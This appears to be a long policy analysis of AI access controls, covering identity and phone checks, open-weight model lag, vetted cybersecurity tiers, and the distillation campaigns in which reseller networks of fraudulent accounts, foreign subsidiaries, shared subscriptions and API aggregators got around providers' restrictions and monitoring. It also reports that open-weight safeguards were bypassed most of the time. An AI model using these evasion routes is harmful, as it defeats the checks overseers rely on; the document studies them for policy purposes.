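Detection matters even more when accounts are paid. If each account also needs a $20 subscription in advance, which the company keeps if it closes the account, a working account costs $22. The stricter check raises that to $40, less than double, while faster detection still multiplies the cost by ten. A check adds little when it is a small part of what the account costs, and a $0.26 phone code is about 1% of such a subscription.

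The comparison also depends on which changes a company can make. The Cambridge prices suggest that SIM rules can make a code dozens of times more expensive, but only governments can change those rules. Companies mostly control detection, but it has a poor record on social media. In tests using purchased activity for NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2024*, most platforms struggled to remove fake accounts. X, which the report praised for good progress, removed half of those identified.

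### Who each check deters

Phone verification deters hardly anyone who has a phone. It mainly affects people who need a second account or a number from another country, and it stops those who don't think that is worth paying an unfamiliar seller a few cents. For an organisation, buying numbers is a small running cost. The check still gives the AI company some information, since accounts that share a number may share an owner.

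A face scan or document check stops far more casual users than a phone check does, including some who are entitled to the service but don't want to hand over a passport. A determined individual can ask a friend to take the check, which is cheaper than forgery. Lending is riskier with a document check than with a phone check because the account carries the friend's real name. If the company bans the named person for what the borrower does, the friend loses access too. The threat of a ban does little to deter a relative who never uses the service, and even less to deter a stranger who has been paid to take the check.

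An organisation that buys identities in bulk can afford almost any check it has to pass only once. Document checks become expensive when each identity supports one account, the AI provider closes misused accounts within days, and a banned identity can't return. Even then, the organisation may switch from posing as thousands of people to applying as a single business through a false company.

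## Moving to services that do not apply the restriction

A restriction at one provider can fail even if nobody evades it, because users who don't want to buy an account or show a passport can often switch to a service that requires neither. The restricted provider can see only that they stopped using its service.

How much use moves to unrestricted services depends on how similar they are to the original, how much effort switching takes, and how many providers the restriction covers. Suppose a chatbot adds an identity check that one user refuses to take. The chatbot is worth ten points to that user, and a rival without a check is worth seven. Finding the rival and getting used to it takes two points of effort, so the user switches. The government then extends the check to the rival. The best service still without one is worth four points, but few people have heard of it and finding it takes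 five points of effort, so the user gives up.

The second rule was no stricter than the first, but it stopped all the use that the first had failed to stop. Extending a restriction to more services removes the best remaining substitute and makes the next one harder to find. A restriction that covers half the market may therefore achieve much less than half of what full coverage would.

### Blocking one piracy site, then 19, then 53

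Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of UK court orders in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. The rounds differed mainly in how many sites they covered. In 2012 the courts ordered six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. The providers had to block 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The orders did not remove the films from the internet, and users could still find the same files through another site, a copy of the blocked site or a VPN.

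The blocks applied to almost everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites in the three months before each block, because a block that changes behaviour should change heavy users most. For 2014 they had monthly records from tracking software on the computers of 24,620 people. For 2012 and 2013 the tracking company released only totals for ten groups of users, so those results are coarser.

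In every round, visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80% to 95%. The table shows what happened elsewhere. Torrent sites help users download files from one another, and file-hosting sites store the files themselves.

| Round | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, one site | Torrent sites up, no clear change at file hosts | Up | No lasting change |
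| 2013, 19 sites | File hosts down, no sign of a fall at torrent sites | Up | Up 8% |
| 2014, 53 sites | Down | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

The percentages are for people who had used the blocked sites, relative to what they would have done without the blocks. The 2014 increase amounts to about one extra viewing session per person every four to six months. Even the widest block made these people only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start using a paid service.

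Danaher and colleagues conclude that a block has to cover many sites to reduce piracy, because people who lose one site usually know another. They attribute the reduction to the effort of finding a new site and learning to use it. Several of the sites blocked in 2013 only collected links to films stored on file hosts. Without the links, the films were harder to find, and visits to the file hosts fell. Visits to torrent sites did not fall, as they should have if people had stopped because they feared the law.

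That argument depends on one of the study's less reliable results. Heavy users of the blocked sites were already turning to other torrent sites before the 2013 block, so the data can't show how the block affected torrent use, and the researchers advise caution about this result. The 2013 rise in streaming is also only marginally significant (p = 0.08) under their most conservative test.

The 2012 block may also have stopped more piracy than the conclusion suggests. In the group that had used The Pirate Bay most, monthly visits to it fell from 231 to 12 per person, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. After adjusting for the general decline in piracy visits during those months, the extra visits replaced only about a fifth of the lost ones. But one visit can produce one download or 20, and some users may have reached copies of The Pirate Bay that the data missed. A Dutch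 study of a similar block, which Danaher and colleagues review, found no lasting fall in total piracy.

Legal services also improved between the rounds. Netflix opened in the UK in January 2012, a few months before the first block, and many more people used paid streaming by 2014. The larger blocks may have worked better partly because users had better legal options. Three rounds are too few to separate this effect from that of the blocks' size, and the researchers followed users for only three months after each round.

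The film industry's main trade body gives unrestricted funding to the research centre behind the study. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees the right to publish whatever the results show (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

Despite these doubts, the 2014 result is hard to explain unless coverage matters in some way. The 53 blocked sites had received only about a quarter of their users' visits to piracy sites, yet visits to the other sites also fell. The researchers decline to say by how much, because those visits were already declining slightly. Blocking a minority of sites can evidently have a wider effect if people rely on them to find the rest.

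### Closing the service or removing the content

Kino.to was a popular German site that collected links to pirated video. After it shut down, people used other piracy sites more, new link sites appeared and legal viewing did not rise, according to research reviewed by Danaher and colleagues. Megaupload, which stored the files itself, held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and its closure in 2012 raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5% to 8.5%.

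When Kino.to closed, the films it linked to stayed online, so a replacement was cheap to build, whereas replacing Megaupload meant collecting the files again. An open-weight AI model is more like the films behind Kino.to, because closing a service that runs the model leaves every downloaded copy in place.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Users excluded from a closed model can switch to an open-weight one, but how close a substitute it is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For a given open-weight model, it finds the first publicly available closed model that scored as high.

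On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 93-day lag depends partly on when Raschka measured it. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and Raschka measured it 29 days later. A lag measured this way grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The gap at release is more useful for judging an access rule because it shows how long a level of ability was available only from closed providers. For the main releases Raschka lists, that gap ranges from 64 to 175 days.

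Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI finds a slightly longer general lag, averaging four months from January to May 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. They used an index that Epoch AI made from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, a working method of attacking a software flaw.

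| Source | What it measures | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December 2026 |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The three-month and six-to-seven-month figures are compatible because they cover different skills and different models, and Epoch AI published its estimate in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Closed models also made an unusual leap in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend on the cybersecurity index. Anthropic gave that model only to vetted users, and Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so it would not lengthen the three-month figure.

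The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a somewhat shorter lag for cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models and finds a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Because AISI used its own tests, its figures don't show whether the lag changed again between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

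Models' relative positions also shift with each release. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it trailed the best closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points.

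### How long an access rule restricts a capability

Suppose a closed model reaches some level of ability on day zero, an open-weight model matches it on day L, and a rule restricting access to the closed model takes effect on day r. The rule keeps that ability from the people it excludes for

L − r days

and for no time at all if r is later than L. For Claude Fable 5.1's general ability, L was 64. A company that checked identities from the day of release would have had about nine weeks. A government that took a year to pass a law would have been ten months too late for that level of ability.

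A standing rule that applies to every new closed model from its release does better. It always keeps the newest L days of progress from the people it excludes, so they stay a few months behind everyone else. But it can't keep any particular ability from them, including a dangerous one, for longer than L days, because by then an open-weight model has it too. Access rules may lengthen this delay if they make it harder to train an open-weight model on a closed model's outputs.

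Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic therefore limited it to trusted organisations that defend software. About five months later, the company's researchers judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong capabilities of the same kind. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from warnings about open ones, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

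Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities in safe hands. That is right about the long run, but the months of delay were useful. Fasano and colleagues report that the vetted organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

The value of a delay depends on whether anyone can prepare during it. A software company can fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, although its customers may be slow to install the fix. A five-month delay would help much less against a biological threat if the defence were a vaccine that takes years to develop. AISI has warned that the shrinking lag leaves cybersecurity defenders less time, according to The Decoder.

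For ordinary uses, the lag of open models behind closed ones offers almost no protection, because people don't need the newest model. A 15-year-old who wants a companion chatbot can be content with a year-old model. If closed chatbots had an age limit, teenagers would therefore have an adequate substitute from the first day, however far the best closed models pulled ahead.

The substitute may also have weaker content controls. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but these techniques did not work on the protected Claude models they tested. An identity check on a closed model can thus move both malicious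 users and adults who merely dislike uploading a passport from a service that refuses some requests to a model that refuses hardly any.

### Is the hardware too expensive?

The largest open-weight models are too big to run on home computers. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes. A good consumer graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take roughly 90 to 120 cards. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve that, with some loss of quality.

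Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. For someone who insists on running a model privately at home, the lag L is therefore closer to a year than to three months.

Most people don't need to own the hardware, because companies run open-weight models and sell access to them. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Difficult tasks are affordable too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on a web browser for about $1,000 each. That price would deter a curious teenager but is unlikely to deter a criminal group that expects to profit.

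### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

Benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score more than its ability.

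Government tests gave similar results. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Aspen Digital reports that British and American evaluators found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still fell significantly short of the newest closed models.

If the ratio between private and public benchmarks also applied to Raschka's index, the 64-day gap would become about four months. That would nearly double the time an access rule provides, which would help anyone trying to fix software, but the time would still run out.

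Most users also don't need full parity. Someone with a particular task needs a model that can do it, possibly with more attempts or more human help than the best model would require. For that person, L ends when an open-weight model becomes good enough at the task, which may be well before it matches the closed model across a whole set of tests. The benchmark lag can therefore understate how long open-weight models take to catch up in general ability and overstate how long they take to become capable of a single task.

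### Can governments regulate the hosts?

Companies that host open-weight models can check customers' identities just as closed providers can. If governments required this of the largest hosts, it would affect many users who can't run a large model themselves. The British piracy blocks suggest that such a rule should cover many hosts at once, because customers of a single covered host could switch to another they already know. If the rule covered every familiar host, some users would give up rather than look for a host they have no reason to trust.

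The rule would be harder to extend to the remaining hosts. The weights are free to copy, so a new host can offer the same model without training its own, much as new link sites replaced Kino.to. A host in a country without the rule can serve foreign customers. A government would then have to block the host's site, which has the same weaknesses as any location block. Customers can also rent general-purpose computers and run the model themselves, which leaves no AI host to regulate, only the company that rents out the machines.

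A rule is easiest to apply before a model's weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API for 12 days before releasing the weights, and during that time it could have refused any customer. Once the weights are out, as The Next Web points out, no developer can enforce a safeguard on the copies. But a rule on publication would have to bind the developers of the best open-weight models, and Moonshot and Zhipu AI are both Chinese. An American or European law could restrict what its own companies publish, but that would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro available and remove Amazon's Ergo, which by Raschka's figures was about three months further behind.

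## Identity and location checks at AI companies, and the accounts that got past them

The developer of a closed model can turn customers away because they cannot download the model. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were checking some customers' identity documents, age, company ownership or line of work. They applied the strictest checks to flagged accounts and to requests for particular capabilities, so most people who sign up for a chatbot never face them.

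### Identity checks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check run by an outside company, Persona. Users must photograph an original passport, driving licence or national identity card with a phone, and sometimes take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs, but Persona has to judge from a photo whether a document is an original.

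Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks, but not at sign-up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, a company spokesperson said the requirement applies to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic has flagged for possible policy violations. For these users, the document check cannot replace monitoring because it happens only after monitoring has flagged the account.

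Press reports have described the check as covering consumers but not the API or enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms this for the clause on verification data, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The clause applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to the Team and Enterprise plans, the developer platform or other services under commercial terms.

That is only what one privacy policy covers, however, and Anthropic also checks some businesses. A representative gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and shows their own ID. Anthropic says it is introducing identity and business checks for "a few use cases". API customers may therefore face a check, but Anthropic does not say that all of them must.

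Anthropic can still ban an account after it passes the identity check. An apparent earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed possible reasons for a ban after verification, including being under 18 or creating the account in an unsupported location. An identity document shows the holder's date of birth, so the check can enforce the age limit. It is much less useful for enforcing location limits, since a passport does not record where its holder lives.

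### Organisation checks and age prediction at OpenAI

OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that it makes no exceptions. In April 2025 the company introduced a more systematic check for organisations that use its API, because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its policies. At first, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, as Biometric Update reported, so one person could verify at least four a year.

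OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to one account or organisation. This kind of limit stops a bulk buyer from spreading the cost of one identity over several accounts. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official business documents and proof that the applicant can act for the business, and may compare these with public registers.

Organisations that fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had. The check therefore protects only the products and models OpenAI puts behind it, and customers who don't need those can skip it. Keeping their existing access also limits the harm to customers OpenAI wrongly rejects. OpenAI does not manually override results, although some applicants can retry or appeal.

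OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT users instead of asking everyone for proof of age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include a user's general topics of conversation, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. If an account seems to belong to a minor, OpenAI moves it to a teen version, which still works but limits content such as sexual and violent roleplay. An adult can reverse the change with a live selfie or an ID, depending on the country.

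Once a user has proved that they are an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. This protects adults from repeated mistakes, but it also removes the only method that might detect a child using an adult's account. A 15-year-old who borrows a verified account is therefore less likely to be detected than one who borrows an account that OpenAI has never checked.

### Countries and owners

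Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China and some other places. Chinese companies got around this restriction by using subsidiaries in permitted countries. A location check cannot detect such a subsidiary, because its address is real and its staff may well work there.

In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the exclusion to cover ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations subject to control from an excluded country, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such countries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that no US AI company had done this before, and that an Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The customers who accounted for that revenue had a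 strong reason to look for ways around the ban.

Ownership is harder to check than identity. Suppose a Chinese company owns a holding company in Singapore, which owns a British startup. The startup's name, address and registration number are genuine, and the British register may list only the Singaporean owner. Anthropic would have to look up the holding company in Singapore's records to learn that its ownership rule applies. A 49% Chinese shareholder would fall below the rule's threshold, so Anthropic would have to judge whether that shareholder controls the firm anyway.

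### Models for vetted users

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company offers it to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and only authorised organisations can use it, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Organisations that want to use the model without these content controls must therefore pass an access control.

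This arrangement began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos had taken 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

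Vetted access is open to more than large institutions. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, independent security researchers on a paid plan can apply for the lowest of three tiers, which includes Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, has two tiers.

| Tier | Open to individuals? | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Yes, on a paid plan | Phishing-resistant sign-in by 15 December 2026 |
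| Anthropic, Red Team Access | No | Stricter security requirements than Defense Access |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | No | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Yes, from age 18 | Standard safeguards stay on for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | No, with some exceptions | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Besides identity, Anthropic considers what an organisation does, whom it works for, and whether a government could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI says that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Biometric Update reports that individuals who want OpenAI's trusted access must pass government ID and know-your-customer checks.

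Both programmes also have controls that apply after approval. Software usually signs in to an API with a key, a kind of password that anyone can copy. In its Defense Access tier, Anthropic makes keys expire every seven days, so a stolen or sold key soon stops working. Customers in that tier must stop using keys by 15 December 2026. An approved employee could still run a request for somebody else, so Anthropic generally requires customers to let it retain data on their use, monitors that data for misuse, and can withdraw access.

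Resale is the other risk. OpenAI does not let Daybreak customers resell access or build it into products for their own clients. With separate approval, Anthropic lets an approved firm's staff use the model on a client's code and give the client a report or a repaired program, but the client may not prompt the model. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that would let clients use the model themselves.

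Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. To get vetted access there, a customer must link their cloud account to an Anthropic profile so that Anthropic can match its approval to the account. On one Google service, the customer must also agree to share data with Anthropic. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join because it does not yet support the human review of flagged requests that the programme normally requires.

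### 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges

The best-documented case of large-scale circumvention at an AI company involved ordinary access to Claude, before any of these tiers existed in their present form. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

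Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objected because the companies were competitors that its terms and regional restrictions excluded.

| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
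| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, and those grades could supply the reward signal for training another model by trial and error. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which produced examples for a new model to learn from. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

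The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The resellers made location and ownership checks on the three companies largely irrelevant, because Anthropic's records listed the resellers' accounts and the excluded companies never had to apply for their own.

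The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It published its conclusions but not the underlying records. Still, request metadata that matches named employees would be hard to explain if the companies were not involved, and Anthropic says other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction, but the scepticism was mainly about Anthropic's own use of other people's work and did not show that the accounts were innocent. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits by then.

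### What 670 exchanges per account means for usage limits

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, or 22 a day if a typical account ran for a month. A programmer whose coding agent calls the model 100 times a day would pass 670 within a week, so the average account would not have stood out by volume. The accounts may have been busier than this, because the networks also carried other customers' requests.

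The number of exchanges per account differed greatly between the companies. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means between 200 and 1,000, its accounts averaged between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges each, or 5 to 25 times the overall average. The remaining accounts averaged about 560.

A limit on each account would have affected Moonshot most, but it would not have capped the total for anyone who could open more accounts:

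accounts needed = exchanges wanted ÷ limit per account

If each account is limited to 670 exchanges over the whole campaign, 16 million exchanges require about 24,000 accounts. Lowering the limit to 100 raises that number to 160,000. At the US price for a phone code, verifying the additional accounts would cost about $35,000, a small sum for a company that trains AI models. A programmer using a coding agent, however, would reach the lower limit on the first day.

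Lower limits can still help indirectly, because a network that has to run 160,000 accounts must keep more payment cards, addresses and schedules separate, which gives the AI company more chances to notice that the accounts are linked. Limits work better when each identity can support only one account, provided the company checks identities on the routes resellers use. In this case, those routes included the API and cloud platforms, and Anthropic's 2026 privacy clause on consumer ID checks does not cover the API.

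### How monitoring found the campaigns

In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

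An entry check assesses one applicant at a time, so it could not have detected a pattern across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, which Anthropic could compare only once the accounts were in use.

Monitoring therefore detected accounts that had passed the entry checks, but it detected them late. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, which is early for such a case, yet the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. Anthropic's description does not give start dates, so the time between the first fraudulent request and its detection is unknown. Closing an account also does not recover the answers its user has already copied.

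Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it said were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Students, independent researchers and new companies often have little public record to check, which may be why impostors chose these categories. Stricter checks will also be hardest on honest applicants with the least paperwork. Anthropic also built classifiers to recognise distillation in API traffic and began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

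### The US agencies' advisory

OpenAI made similar accusations in early 2026, and in April the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. It lists Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok models among the targets, alongside Claude and GPT.

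The agencies describe more routes than Anthropic did. Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developer teams, which is cheaper than paying per request. Some requests went through legitimate services that offer many companies' models through one API and automatically hide details about the user. If one route closed, software switched the traffic to another.

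The advisory suggests that the tighter checks Anthropic announced in February did not keep Moonshot out. It reports that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, to train Kimi K3. Moonshot may have used routes that Anthropic had not yet tightened, or accounts that its monitoring missed.

Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It says DeepSeek took data from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also says Moonshot distilled one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no account check could have prevented that. The agencies may also have drawn on the AI companies' own reports, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation of what Anthropic reported.

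The agencies recommend that AI companies look for accounts that use far more than their subscription price would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at maximum capacity, and volumes typical of a large enterprise. These signals would help find shared subscriptions and accounts as busy as Moonshot's. An account with 670 exchanges might trigger none of them, so the agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and API services to compare their records.

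### Distillation on a small scale

Large distillation campaigns are the easiest to detect, but much smaller ones can also be useful. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples to improve one of Alibaba's models.

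At the average rate per account in the Anthropic case, eight accounts could produce 5,000 answers. The researchers may have generated many more answers than they kept, and the report does not describe how they got access. But eight accounts with ordinary volumes would give monitoring systems very little activity to link together.

Access controls also don't stop people who never had an account from reusing a model's answers. A Chinese team with a dataset of those answers can train several models on it or pass it on. Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

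### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

US officials and people familiar with Chinese developers disagree about how much this circumvention matters. US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The official said the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

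The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but not how much worse their models would have been without it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and neither side has presented such a test.

If distillation explains most of the narrowing, stricter account checks that kept Chinese developers away from a new closed model might delay a matching open-weight model by months. If distillation is one factor among several, even a perfect check would cause a much shorter delay. An imperfect check might cause almost none, since the Shanghai researchers needed so few answers.

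### Honest customers caught by the checks

On their help pages, the companies acknowledge that their checks make mistakes but do not give error rates. OpenAI says age prediction "is not perfect", and Anthropic says verification can fail because of a blurry photo, an expired document or a technical fault.

Monitoring, like a document check, can flag more honest customers than fraudulent ones when fraud is rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its monitoring flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 49,900 honest ones. About seven in ten flagged accounts would be honest, so banning every flagged account would be a serious mistake.

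Asking the flagged users for ID, as Anthropic does with some accounts, reduces the harm to honest users. At a rejection rate of 10.5%, about 5,200 of the 49,900 honest users would fail their first attempt, and most of them could probably pass on another try. But some honest users would leave rather than hand over a passport, and a fraudulent user with a borrowed or bought identity might pass.

The agencies also recommend that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful for training. This gives customers no chance to prove their identity. Chinese companies already run quality tests to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers are less likely to run these tests, so one wrongly flagged by monitoring could get worse answers for months without knowing there was anything to appeal.

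## Know-your-customer rules: the banking model and the proposals for AI

The identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI are company policy, so each company decides whom to check and what to do with the results. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would make such checks a legal duty, as they already are for banks. Since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks have had to keep records on their customers and report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress has added to their duties several times. The AI proposals borrow heavily from those duties, so the banks' experience is a useful guide to how the proposals might work.

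### What a bank has to do

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. The bank then verifies this information, for example by inspecting a passport or driving licence or by checking a credit agency's records, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

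The identity record a bank keeps gives people who could easily pass the check a reason not to offend. A customer who commits fraud a year after opening an account knows the police can follow up the name and address on file. A simple age check can't deter people this way, because a face scan may keep a 14-year-old out but need not record whom it let in. The bank's record deters only customers who used their own identity, since a borrowed or bought one leads to somebody else.

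When a company opens a bank account, the name on the account doesn't identify the people behind the company. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers these rules, introduced an explicit duty to identify those people in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). According to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, a bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it. If five partners own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the person in control. In 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat these checks whenever an existing corporate customer opens another account, which saves paperwork but removes a chance to notice that the owners have changed.

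The bank must also compare its customers with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. This check stops only people who are already on a list and whose real names the bank knows.

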